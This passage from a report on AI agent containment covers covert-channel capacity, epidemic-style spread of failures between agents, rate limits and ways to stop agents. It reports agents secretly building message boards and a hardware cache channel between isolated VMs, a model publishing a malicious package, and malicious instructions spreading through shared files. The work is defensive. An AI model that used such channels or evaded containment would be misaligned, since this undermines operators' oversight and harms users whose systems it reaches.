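Agents may still find a channel that the operator has missed or can't afford to close. If it depends on requests to a service, a rate limit caps how much information it can carry. Suppose each request is one of N choices that the receiving agent can tell apart. In n requests, the sender can produce at most Nⁿ different sequences, which can carry at most log₂(Nⁿ) = n log₂ N bits. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) At r requests a second, therefore,

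capacity ≤ r × log₂ N bits per second.

If an agent can request any of 1,024 packages and another agent can find out which one it chose, each request carries at most 10 bits. At one request a second, the channel carries at most 10 bits a second, or 4.5 kB an hour. If the receiver sees the same thing whatever the sender does, as noninterference requires, the capacity is zero.

N has to include every difference the receiver can detect. If the sender can also choose between 16 distinguishable moments for each request, N rises from 1,024 to 16,384 and each request can carry 14 bits. A token bucket also allows an initial burst, so with b permits in the bucket at the start, the total over t seconds is at most (b + rt) × log₂ N bits.

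The table shows the minimum time to send three items at one request a second, without an initial burst. The archive is the same size as a private one that agents copied during the Hugging Face breach.

| Item | 1,024 choices per request | 1,000 bytes of free text per request |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key of 256 bits | 26 seconds | 1 second |
| Notes of 3 kB | 40 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Archive of 16 MB | 148 days | 4.4 hours |

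The limit makes it impractical to send the archive through the 1,024-choice channel, but it hardly protects the key. If the operator cuts the rate to one request every ten seconds, sending the archive takes about four years, but sending the key takes only about four minutes. To prevent the key from being sent within a day, the operator would have to allow no more than 25 requests a day, which would make the repository useless to a coding agent. A short message can also contain the address and password of a large file stored elsewhere. Secrets therefore need isolation, and the simplest form is to keep them out of the sandbox.

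Replacing free text with a fixed list often helps more than lowering the rate. In the example, it cuts the capacity by a factor of 800. Shortening the list then helps little, because halving it from 1,024 choices to 512 saves only one bit per request.

Limits on each agent don't cap the total. If 1,200 agents can each send 10 bits a second, together they could send the archive in about three hours. The operator therefore also needs a limit on the whole group, as with nested rate limits.

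A rate limiter has no effect on channels that don't pass through it. OpenAI's test agents communicated between separate microVMs through shared hardware and storage, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*. Most of these channels were slow and hard for models to use, and in most tests OpenAI had pointed the agents to the channel or given them a method. Separate hosts would remove the channels that depend on shared processors. Giving each of the five tenants in the illustrative fleet its own host would require five hosts instead of four. Agents of the same tenant could still communicate through the hardware, but that matters less if they already work with the same data.

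### Whether agents should communicate at all

OpenAI does not consider communication between agents a problem in itself. It trains some models to delegate work to sub-agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. Banning all communication would make sub-agents useless, since they have to report their results. In July, by contrast, agents with unrelated tasks communicated through a channel that nobody had approved.

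The first argument for forbidding communication by default is that the message board added a lot to what each agent could do. Agents built on discoveries from other runs and divided up the work, which makes it much harder to predict a group's harm by testing agents one at a time. Shared answers also make evaluations unreliable, because the runs are no longer independent. Most agents with separate tasks don't need to communicate, so a ban would do little to hinder their work.

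Giving agents an approved way to communicate may also encourage them to communicate in unauthorised ways. OpenAI believes its models started improvising channels because training with the official tool had taught them that working with other agents is useful. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI hasn't reported an experiment that compares models trained with and without the tool, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

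A ban on communication between agents works only if it is enforced. OpenAI's agents built their message boards in runs where communication was already off, and the operator had less insight into those messages than an official tool would have given it. The agent that left the note on May 12 only wanted a missing file. If it could have reported the problem to the operator, it might have had no reason to write to other agents, but nobody has tested whether agents would use such an option when a task still rewards them for finding an answer.

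In practice, the two positions are fairly close. OpenAI now treats communication outside approved channels as a containment failure, which in effect forbids it by default and allows exceptions. The most sensible exception is for agents working on the same task, which can communicate through a broker. Agents with separate tasks should need explicit permission, and there is rarely a good reason to grant it in evaluations.

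## How limits slow the spread of a failure

Agents that share infrastructure always have some contact, through brokers, common files or channels that the operator has missed, so a failure in one agent can spread to others. The failure may be a malicious instruction, a harmful package or a mistake that other agents build on. To contain it, the operator has to find and stop the affected agents faster than the failure spreads.

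### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe the early spread of a disease by its reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects. For agents,

R = contacts per hour × chance that a contact passes the failure on × hours until the operator stops the agent.

Suppose, for illustration, that an affected agent contacts 12 others an hour, one contact in 20 passes the failure on, and the operator stops the agent after four hours. Each affected agent then passes the failure to an average of R = 12 × 0.05 × 4 = 2.4 others, and the fifth generation has about 80 agents. If a rate limit cuts contacts to four an hour, R falls to 0.8 and each generation is smaller on average than the last. The outbreak then affects an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first.

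Individual outbreaks differ a lot from these averages. About 11% of outbreaks with an R of 2.4 die out early because the first few agents happen not to pass the failure on. With an R of 0.8, an outbreak can reach 20 or 30 agents by chance.

The formula also gives the operator a deadline for stopping each affected agent. To keep R below 1, the deadline is 100 minutes at 12 contacts an hour and five hours at four contacts an hour. A limit can help even if R stays above 1. At six contacts an hour, R is 1.2, but the number of active affected agents doubles about every seven hours, compared with every 80 minutes at 12 contacts an hour.

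This calculation assumes that agents contact each other at random, that all agents are equally active and susceptible, and that each contact is independent. None of these assumptions is quite true. Agents mostly contact others on the same task, and a coordinating agent has far more contacts than its sub-agents. Agents that run the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so an instruction that works on one may work on nearly all of them.

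R also doesn't cover failures that reach every agent from one source. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that a widely distributed file or extension can affect a whole population without any agent passing it on. A harmful package in a shared repository reaches agents this way.

A channel that everyone reads has a similar effect. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) calculates R as the number of agents that read each message, times the chance that a reader follows the message and passes it on. On a forum that all 200 agents of the illustrative fleet read, each post has 199 readers, so R exceeds 1 if that chance is above about 0.5%. The operator has to limit how many agents a post can reach. Limiting how often an agent posts doesn't help much, because one post is enough to spread the failure.

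### Separating groups

Suppose the illustrative fleet has an R of 2.4 and agents contact each other at random across all five tenants. If the outbreak takes off, it reaches about 88% of the fleet, or 176 agents. Only a fifth of an agent's contacts are within its own tenant, so blocking contact between tenants cuts R to about 0.47 if agents don't replace the blocked contacts. If they contact agents of their own tenant instead, R starts at 2.4 again, but the outbreak can't spread beyond the tenant's 40 agents.

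An operator who checks each group of agents on its own can miss an outbreak that partly separated groups sustain together. Suppose there are two groups, and each affected agent passes a failure to 0.6 agents in its own group and 0.5 in the other. Neither group could sustain an outbreak alone, but their combined R is 1.1, which is enough to sustain one. Matsuoka gives a similar example with two unequal groups, where isolating them and preventing harmful instructions from persisting reduces the combined R from 1.092 to 0.381. Those numbers are also invented, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how well isolation works in practice.

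### Lessons from computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In July 2001, the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson observed that an infected machine tries to connect to as many different machines as possible, while a healthy one makes fewer connections and mostly returns to machines it has recently contacted. He proposed limiting only the rate of connections to new machines. When he tested this limit on records of web browsing, it hardly affected normal traffic.

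*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a working throttle. A machine could connect freely to the last five addresses it had used. Connections to other addresses waited in a queue, which released one a second. If the queue reached 100 connection attempts, the throttle blocked all new connections.

The throttle stopped the worm Nimda in a quarter of a second, after a single connection got through. It took 5.4 seconds to stop a test worm that tried 20 connections a second, and five got through. A worm that tried only one new machine a second would never fill the queue, so the throttle would not stop it, but it would also spread much more slowly.

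Twycross and Williamson then released Nimda on a network of 16 vulnerable machines and varied how many had the throttle:

| Machines with the throttle | Spread | Worm traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 16 in just over 20 minutes | 100% |
| 25% | Little change | About 75% |
| 50% | Little change | Less than 50% |
| 75% | About half the machines in the same time; not all 16 after 70 minutes | About 10% |
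| All | None | Quickly fell to zero |

The throttle restricts what leaves a machine, so it protects the machine's neighbours but not the machine itself. Even when half the machines were throttled, the other half still infected the whole network. An optional limit is therefore likely to fail, because the tenant who applies it bears the inconvenience while the others get the benefit. The operator should apply the limit to every tenant.

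Moore, Shannon and colleagues judged in *Internet Quarantine* (2003) that Williamson's original throttle could slow a worm up to tenfold if every machine had it, but that the worm would still spread exponentially. The later version stopped Nimda completely, probably because it also blocked any machine whose queue was full. An agent platform could do the same by freezing an agent that keeps trying to contact new recipients. This would work well only if healthy agents mostly return to the same contacts, as people's computers did.

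Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code-Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten connection attempts a second from each infected one. They compared two defences, each used by every machine. To keep infections below 1% over 24 hours, a defence that blocked the addresses of infected machines had to react within 20 minutes. A defence that blocked messages containing the worm had two hours, because one description of the worm was enough to block every copy.

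The 20-minute deadline agrees with the formula for R. An infected machine makes 12,000 attempts in 20 minutes, and a random internet address has about a 1 in 11,930 chance of belonging to a vulnerable machine, so R is almost exactly 1.

The faster a worm spreads, the less time there is to contain it. Against a worm making 100 attempts a second, the first defence had to react within 3 minutes and the second within 18 to keep infections to 10%. At 1,000 attempts a second, the second defence had only 2 minutes. People rarely respond that quickly, so Moore and colleagues concluded that the response had to be automatic.

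The defence also had to cover nearly every route. When three quarters of customer networks filtered out the worm after two hours, it still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filtering by the 40 best-connected internet providers kept infections below 5%. But against a worm making 100 attempts a second, even the top 100 providers couldn't keep infections below 18%, however fast they reacted, because the worm spread through the 0.3% of paths between networks that they didn't cover. A single overlooked route between agents could let a failure spread in a similar way.

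A limit that would have stopped Code-Red may be far too loose for agents. Code-Red made thousands of attempts for each successful infection, but a failure may need only a few contacts to spread between agents, because they routinely read and act on what other agents write.

### Experiments with language-model agents

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested how readily an agent continues another agent's unsafe work, using four model configurations in 20 scenarios. Agents took the harmful action in 0–5% of runs on normal tasks, but in 40–95% of runs when they received an unfinished task in which the previous agent was about to take it. The rate for unfinished tasks was 5–45 percentage points higher than when agents received the harmful request directly.

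Each configuration ran each scenario only once per condition, so one run changes a result by five points. The test presented the unsafe work as the agent's own history, which probably has more influence than a message from an unfamiliar sender. It also didn't measure whether the agent would pass the problem on, so these percentages can't go directly into the formula for R. But they suggest that the chance of a contact passing on the failure could be far above the 5% in the example. At 40%, with four hours until the agent stops, R stays below 1 only if the agent has less than one contact every 96 minutes. Few multi-agent systems could work under that limit, so the operator would have to block contacts or check their content.

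Wu and colleagues also checked whether supposedly separate evaluation runs could communicate. In one public tool's default setup, containers shared a network, and three test messages crossed from one to another. Disabling the receiver's network blocked the transfer. In another tool, which gave each run its own network, the same kind of direct connection failed. The test involved no language model, and the team didn't observe an outbreak that passed through several agents.

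*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) observed such chains in simulations. Each of its 36 settings, such as a customer-support team or a household, had 3–12 personal assistants. The assistants had private memories and couldn't message each other, but their users exchanged files. Malicious instructions placed in one file spread through files that the assistants later wrote. In larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, the instructions reached 60–80% of the assistants, in chains of up to eight steps. The main attack needed the assistants to contact an outside service, so strict network isolation would have prevented it. A version without that service weakened at every step.

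*AgentWorm* (2026) measured how often a malicious message took hold in the next agent and used that rate to project its spread through a large network. With five contacts per interaction cycle and a success rate of 84%, each affected agent initially adds 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others per cycle. Assuming that people clear 5% of affected agents per cycle, the projected share of agents affected approaches its maximum of about 97% within seven or eight cycles.

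The 4.2 figure is a rate per cycle. An affected agent would stay active for 20 cycles on average, so R as defined here would be about 84. To get R below 1 through faster response alone, the operator would have to stop each agent within a quarter of a cycle. Isolation looks more promising because, according to Matsuoka, sandboxing broke the chain of infection in the AgentWorm tests.

Ordinary errors can spread too, and the shape of the network affects how fast. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) studied error cascades among five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each of three network shapes. In a fully connected network, an error can reach every agent in one step. In a star, where all messages pass through a central agent, it needs at most two steps. In a chain, it needs four. The paper's model of the spread, fitted to records of real attacks, had a mean squared error of 0.029, or a typical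 error of about 17 percentage points in the share of affected agents. The model is therefore too imprecise for setting exact limits.

The network's shape also helps an operator trace a failure. *INFA-Guard* (2026) notes that an affected agent must have received the failure from a direct neighbour, so the operator can check the neighbours first and follow the connections back to the source. This only works if the operator knows all the connections, because agents that communicate through a hidden message board would appear unconnected.

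Researchers have studied attacks much more than containment. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found 3.9 on attacks for every one on defence. An experiment that ran the same fleet with different contact limits and degrees of separation would be very useful.

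### How much harm one agent can do before it stops

Even if a failure never spreads, the first agent can do damage until somebody stops it. The token bucket limits the agent to at most b + rt actions in time t. If it allows a burst of b = 5 irreversible actions and then r = 10 an hour, an agent that the operator stops after six hours has taken at most 5 + 10 × 6 = 65. The six hours start with the first harmful action, so they include the time before anybody notices.

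In OpenAI's September incident, more than two hours passed between the alert and the manual stop. Under the limit above, an agent could take 25 actions in two hours. Stopping it within six minutes would reduce this to six actions, but no response can prevent the first five, because the agent can take them all at once.

A failure does more harm as it spreads to more agents. An outbreak with an R of 0.8 affects five agents on average. If each has its own bucket and runs for six hours, together they can take 325 irreversible actions. A single bucket shared by the whole fleet would cap the total, but with the same settings, all 200 agents together could take only ten such actions an hour in normal operation.

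### Actions that need permission instead of a rate

The main objection to this bound is that it only limits the number of actions, and a single action can do all the damage. A limit of 65 deletions doesn't help if the first one deletes the company's database. Matsuoka recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which a model in a security evaluation published a malicious package to a public repository. Any rate limit above zero would have allowed the model to publish the package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

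The objection is right, and such actions need a permission rule. The agent can propose them, but a person or a program outside the model must approve each one before it goes ahead. The rule can also prohibit an action entirely. Matsuoka recommends read-only access to files, backups that the agents' credentials can't change, and software that rejects bulk deletions. These measures work even if the operator doesn't understand why the agent has failed.

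Human approval is practical only for rare actions. If each of the 200 agents requested ten approvals an hour and each took 30 seconds to check, the operator would need about 17 people working constantly, and they would probably soon start approving requests without reading them. It makes sense to require approval for actions like publishing software, making payments and deleting backups, and to use rate limits where each action does only a little harm. Rate limits also give some protection against actions that the operator did not recognise as dangerous in advance.

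### How to stop an agent

An operator can stop an agent in several steps. Each leaves different evidence for investigators and costs a different amount of work:

| Step | What can continue | What investigators keep | What work is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent | All its actions, at a lower rate | A live record of what it tries to do | Some time |
| Freeze it | Jobs it has started elsewhere | Its memory, files and running processes | Little, unless outside connections time out |
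| Cut off its network | Commands inside the sandbox | Its files and a log of blocked connections | Transfers in progress and steps that need outside services |
| Revoke its credentials | Actions that need no credential | The services' logs of past use | Work by every agent that shares the credential |
| End it | Jobs elsewhere and notes left in shared stores | Only what the operator has saved | Everything not saved outside the sandbox |

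Slowing an agent is a suitable response to a weak alarm, and it can contain a failure before a person gets involved. In the example with 12 contacts an hour, suppose a monitor automatically cuts the rate to three an hour after 30 minutes, and a person stops the agent after four hours. The agent makes 6 contacts in the first half hour and 10.5 in the remaining three and a half hours, so R is 16.5 × 0.05 = 0.825 instead of 2.4. But slowing is not enough if the agent may be about to do something irreversible.

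Freezing usually preserves the most evidence. The operator has to freeze the sandbox, the agent's sub-agents, and the program that calls the model, which may run elsewhere and have other tools. If the operator only cuts off the network, the agent keeps running and may change or delete files that investigators need. Leaving it running without a network makes sense mainly when investigators want to see what it tries next and have already copied its files.

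Whether the operator should first freeze an agent or revoke its credentials depends on the failure. If the agent has passed its credentials to others, the operator should revoke those credentials immediately, because freezing the agent won't stop anyone else from using them. Revoking them is much easier if each run has separate credentials.

Before ending an agent, the operator should save its memory, disk and conversation. Ending the agent may not end the failure, because a new agent may read harmful instructions left in a memory store, configuration file or shared document and start the outbreak again. Matsuoka therefore advises operators to find and reset every place where such instructions could persist.

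## Calculating limits for a fleet of agents

An operator can work out limits for the illustrative fleet of 200 agents from a few inputs. Most of the values here are assumptions, which a real operator would replace with figures from its own logs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Busy agents | 70 of 200: 30 in one tenant, ten in each of the other four | Assumed |
| Pace of a busy agent | One model call every 6 seconds, or ten a minute | Assumed |
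| Length of a task | 40 model calls in sequence, or 4 minutes | Assumed |
| Endpoint capacity | 1,000 model calls a minute | Assumed |
| Repository capacity | 1,200 requests a minute | Assumed |
| Package requests | 20 per task | Assumed |
| Time to stop a runaway agent | 2 hours | OpenAI's September incident |
| Tolerable irreversible actions before the stop | 20 per tenant | Assumed |

Together, the busy agents make 700 model calls a minute, an average of 3.5 per agent across the whole fleet. That matches the median pace at Harvard if each command takes one model call. This example assumes a sixth of the endpoint capacity in the earlier one, because limits hardly matter when most of a server is idle.

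### How delay accumulates

An agent can't send its next model call until it has the answer to the last one, so delays add up. If a limiter holds each of 40 calls for 2 seconds, the task takes 80 seconds longer. A 4-minute task then takes 5 minutes 20 seconds, and the agent completes 11.25 tasks an hour instead of 15. Sub-agents working in parallel wait at the same time, so only the delays along the longest chain of calls lengthen the task.

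Calls also wait in queues, even when the endpoint has spare capacity on average. The simplest queueing formula is

mean time in the system = service time ÷ (1 − utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of capacity in use. If the endpoint is treated as one server that handles one call at a time, the service time is 60 ÷ 1,000 = 0.06 seconds. Real servers generate many answers at once over several seconds, but the six-second round already includes that time.

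| Utilisation | Time in the system | Waiting per call | Waiting per task | Waiting per task with bursty calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.2 s | 0.14 s | 5.6 s | 28 s |
| 90% | 0.6 s | 0.54 s | 21.6 s | 108 s |

The formula assumes that calls arrive independently and at random. Agents' calls wait longer than it predicts because they come in clusters, for example when sub-agents start together or a scheduled job begins on the hour. If all 70 busy agents call at once, the last call waits about 4 seconds, even if the endpoint was idle before.

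The last column uses an approximation that John Kingman published in 1961. It multiplies the waiting time from the simple formula by (c_a² + c_s²)/2, where c_a is the standard deviation of the gaps between calls divided by their mean, and c_s is the same ratio for service times. Both are 1 in the simple formula. If c_a is 3 and c_s is still 1, the wait is five times as long.

Operators therefore have to plan for peaks. In an AWS example, three applications peak at 3,000, 2,000 and 2,000 requests a minute. If those peaks coincide, they exceed a quota of 6,000, even if the daily average is within it. For the fleet, a total limit of 900 calls a minute keeps the endpoint at or below 90%.

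### Three policies for the model endpoint

Under equal fixed limits, each of the 200 agents gets 900 ÷ 200 = 4.5 calls a minute, with a bucket of 25 permits for bursts. A busy agent empties the bucket in about five minutes. After that it makes one call every 13.3 seconds instead of every 6, which adds 4 minutes 53 seconds to a 40-call task. Together, the 70 busy agents make 315 calls a minute, enough for 315 × 60 ÷ 40 = 473 tasks an hour.

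A policy that lends unused capacity guarantees each tenant 180 calls a minute and divides the rest equally among tenants that need more. The busy tenant borrows 120 calls a minute from the others, so all 700 calls get through and the fleet completes 1,050 tasks an hour. At 70% utilisation, each task waits 5.6 seconds.

With reserved capacity, each tenant has its own servers, which can handle 200 calls a minute but admit only 180. The busy tenant needs 300, so the limit slows each of its agents to one call every 10 seconds and adds 2 minutes 40 seconds to each task. The other four tenants can make all the calls they need. The fleet makes 580 calls a minute and completes 870 tasks an hour.

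| Policy | Tasks per hour | Worst tenant's delay per task | Most calls by one runaway agent in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed limits | 473 | 4 min 53 s | 295 |
| Lending | 1,050 | 5.6 s | 54,000 |
| Reserved capacity | 870 | 2 min 40 s | 10,800 |

The last column assumes that the runaway agent starts many sub-agents, whose calls count against its limit, and that the other agents are idle. With 70 agents busy, a runaway agent in a quiet tenant could still make 12,000 calls an hour under lending, which would raise utilisation to 90% and the wait per task to 21.6 seconds for everyone. Under reserved capacity, it would slow only its own tenant.

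### What changes the choice of policy

The ranking depends mainly on how long agents stay busy and whether the busy ones belong to the same tenant. The total demand is the same in all three cases:

| Busy agents | Fixed limits | Lending | Reserved capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 in one tenant and ten in each other, for hours | 473 tasks an hour | 1,050 | 870 |
| 14 in each tenant, for hours | 473 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
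| All 200 in turn, 4 minutes at a time | 1,050 | 1,050 | Just under 1,050 |

In the third case, each agent works for 4 minutes and then waits about 7.4 minutes. Fixed limits are the best choice here. The 25 saved permits and the refill together cover a whole task, so the limits don't delay it, and they hold a runaway agent to 295 calls an hour. In the second case, reserved capacity completes as much work as lending and isolates the tenants better. But waits are five times as long, at 28 seconds per task, because each tenant's share of the endpoint is five times slower than the whole.

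Lending spare capacity is best for the uneven fleet if the operator also sets a ceiling for each agent. Without a ceiling, a single agent could use all the spare capacity overnight.

### The cost of false alarms

A ceiling also slows some healthy agents, such as those running several sub-agents at once. The daily cost is

number of agents × share of healthy agents throttled × work each loses.

Suppose a ceiling of 15 calls a minute throttles 3% of the 200 agents each day, and each throttled agent loses half an hour of work, or 7.5 tasks. The fleet then loses 45 tasks a day, which costs $225 at $5 per task.

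The expected harm avoided is the chance of a runaway agent each day, times the harm the ceiling prevents. Without a ceiling, a runaway agent could make 108,000 calls in two hours at night. At $0.05 per call, that costs $5,400. The table compares two ceilings, both with a bucket of 25 permits:

| Ceiling per minute | Healthy agents throttled each day (assumed) | Daily cost of false alarms | Runaway agent's calls in two hours | Harm avoided per runaway agent |
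|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3% | $225 | 1,825 | $5,309 |
| 40 | 0.5% | $37.50 | 4,825 | $5,159 |

A ceiling of 15 is worth having if an agent runs away at least once every 24 days, and a ceiling of 40 if it happens at least once every 138 days. Lowering the ceiling from 40 to 15 costs an extra $187.50 a day but saves only $150 per runaway agent, so it would be worthwhile only if there were more than 1.25 runaways a day on average. The operator should therefore choose 40, which limits a runaway agent to 2,425 calls an hour.

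This conclusion depends on the harm per call. If each call could do $5 of damage, the lower ceiling would save $15,000 more per runaway agent and would be the better choice if a runaway occurred at least every 80 days.

### Limits for the package repository

A busy agent completes a task every four minutes. Each task needs 20 package requests, usually in a burst at the start, so the agent averages 20 ÷ 4 = 5 requests a minute. A bucket that holds 40 permits and gains ten a minute allows twice the normal burst and twice the normal rate. A runaway agent can make up to 40 + 600 = 640 requests in an hour.

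These limits don't protect the repository if many agents install software at once. All 200 agents could together send 8,000 requests, enough to keep it busy for nearly seven minutes. Each tenant therefore also needs a bucket, with 200 permits and a refill of 200 a minute. The busy tenant needs 30 × 5 = 150 a minute, which leaves 50 to spare. Over the long run, the five tenants together can send 1,000 requests a minute, or 83% of capacity. The limit for writes is zero.

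### Limits for irreversible actions

For irreversible actions, the operator bases the limits on how much harm it can tolerate. If stopping an agent takes two hours, a tenant's bucket of ten permits that refills at five an hour allows at most b + rt = 10 + 5 × 2 = 20 actions in that time. This is enough if the tenant's 40 agents together normally need about three an hour. Giving each agent its own bucket of two permits, refilled at one an hour, limits a single runaway agent to four actions over the same two hours. The most dangerous actions still need approval.

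The limiter has to count actions when it admits them, not when they finish. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) illustrates this with three transfers of $2,000 requested at the same time under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third.

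Dogwood is a language for such rules. Two examples in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* seem to share a weakness. One allows one transfer per approval, and the other forbids a second transfer within a minute of the last. Both check only for completed transfers, so two simultaneous requests could both pass.

Another of AWS's examples allows at most three transfers in five minutes, which still adds up to about 72 in two hours. The count covers only one session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier, so it can reset the count by starting a new session. AWS warns customers not to rely on this rule against a determined caller. The fleet's limiter should count by a credential that agents can't choose, and over a longer period. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives 24 hours as the longest window for these rules.

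### Testing the limits

The operator can first replay recorded work, including the busiest hour, and log which calls the limiter would refuse without refusing them. AWS offers a log-only mode like this for its rules. If the limiter would throttle more than the assumed 0.5% of healthy agents a day, the ceiling is too tight or the assumption is wrong. A replay doesn't show how agents respond to refusals, so a small live trial should follow. The trial should count only tasks that meet their quality requirement, because more throughput can distort tool calls, as the TideSand tests showed.

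The next test adds one runaway agent, which can be a harmless program that starts many sub-agents and calls the model as fast as it can. It should get no more than 2,425 calls in an hour. Its 40 calls a minute raise utilisation from 70% to 74%, so the wait per task should rise only from 5.6 to about 6.8 seconds, or somewhat more with bursty traffic. The operator should repeat the test at night, when there is more capacity to borrow, and time how long staff take to notice and stop the agent. Lowering a limit may not work instantly either, since changes can take up to 30 seconds to apply, according to AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway*.

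The third test cuts off a shared service. If the package repository is down for ten minutes, the busy tenant's 30 agents may have 600 requests waiting when the repository returns. The tenant's bucket admits 200 at once and the other 400 over the next two minutes. If the backlog takes much longer to clear, retries are probably adding to the load.

The operator should also switch off the limiter itself to test how the system behaves without it. By default, AWS's gateway admits requests when its rate-limiting service is unavailable. That is sensible for model calls, because a limiter fault would otherwise stop all work, but irreversible actions should stop until the limiter works again.

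Some signs that a limit is wrong appear only in daily use. A limit is too tight if calls wait at the limiter while the endpoint has spare capacity, or if tasks take longer although the servers are no slower. It is too loose if one tenant's busy periods slow the others, or if a runaway agent exceeds the calculated maximum. A limit that healthy agents never reach isn't necessarily too loose, because it may be there to stop rare failures.

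Changing a limit can reset the counts. In AWS's system, adding or updating a rule that depends on past actions ends all active sessions, and new ones start with an empty history, so an agent that had used up its allowance would get a new one.

### What the published guidance recommends

AWS's advice follows much the same structure. Its *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* (2026) gives an example that caps each user at 20 requests a minute within a group limit of 100, and a request must pass both limits. Separate limits apply to calling an agent and to using resources through it. If the agent uses its own identity for the resources, limits on the user no longer apply, so the operator has to set limits for the agent too.

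AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* recommends limiting requests, tokens and open connections together. An agent could stay within the fleet's call limits while using unusually many tokens per call or keeping a connection open for a long time.

The example limits of 20,000 to 80,000 tokens a minute per user would be too low for many agents. With requests of the median length that Zheng, Jiang and colleagues recorded, a busy agent in the fleet would need about 700,000 tokens a minute, unless the limiter discounts cached text.

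Default quotas are no substitute for limits on harm. AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists a default of five deletions a second per session for entries in an agent's memory, and 20 a second for the whole account. These quotas protect the service but not the customer's data, because one session could still delete 36,000 entries in two hours. Four sessions deleting at the full rate could use up the account's allowance.

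AWS's *AGENTREL08-BP03 Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation* recommends dedicated capacity for high-priority agents. It also suggests combining concurrency, token use and queue length into a contention score, but gives no threshold for acting on it. AWS warns against both fully separate infrastructure for tenants that don't need it and a single pool without limits at each layer. This is consistent with the fleet calculation, in which reserving capacity means the fleet completes 180 fewer tasks an hour when demand is uneven, but no fewer when it is even. AWS doesn't explain how to estimate this loss.

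OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, focuses more on attacks and failures. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists cascading failures and rogue agents among the ten main risks. The security company Aikido summarises the remedies for cascading failures as isolation boundaries, rate limits, circuit breakers and testing before deployment.

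OWASP's *Input threats* recommends per-agent and per-session caps on tool calls, outbound requests and workflow steps, with tighter caps for agents that process untrusted content. It advises operators to base the thresholds on usage data and to end an agent that breaks a hard limit. That makes sense for irreversible actions, but if operators ended an agent for exceeding the endpoint's ceiling, a false alarm would lose a whole task or more instead of half an hour of work.

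In the one calculation OWASP gives, an attack that needs 10,000 interactions takes about 167 hours at one a minute, which leaves time to detect it. In the fleet, one agent at the ceiling of 40 a minute would need about four hours, but all 200 agents together could do it in 11 minutes at the total limit of 900 a minute. This is why OWASP also recommends a cap on total use.

Neither organisation estimates how many tasks go unfinished because of a limit, how many healthy agents the limit slows, or how much harm it prevents for a given response time. AWS's *Appendix A* grades the risk of ignoring each practice only as high, medium or low. Per-tenant limits and separate capacity for priority agents both get the highest grade, so the grades don't help an operator with limited time decide which to introduce first.
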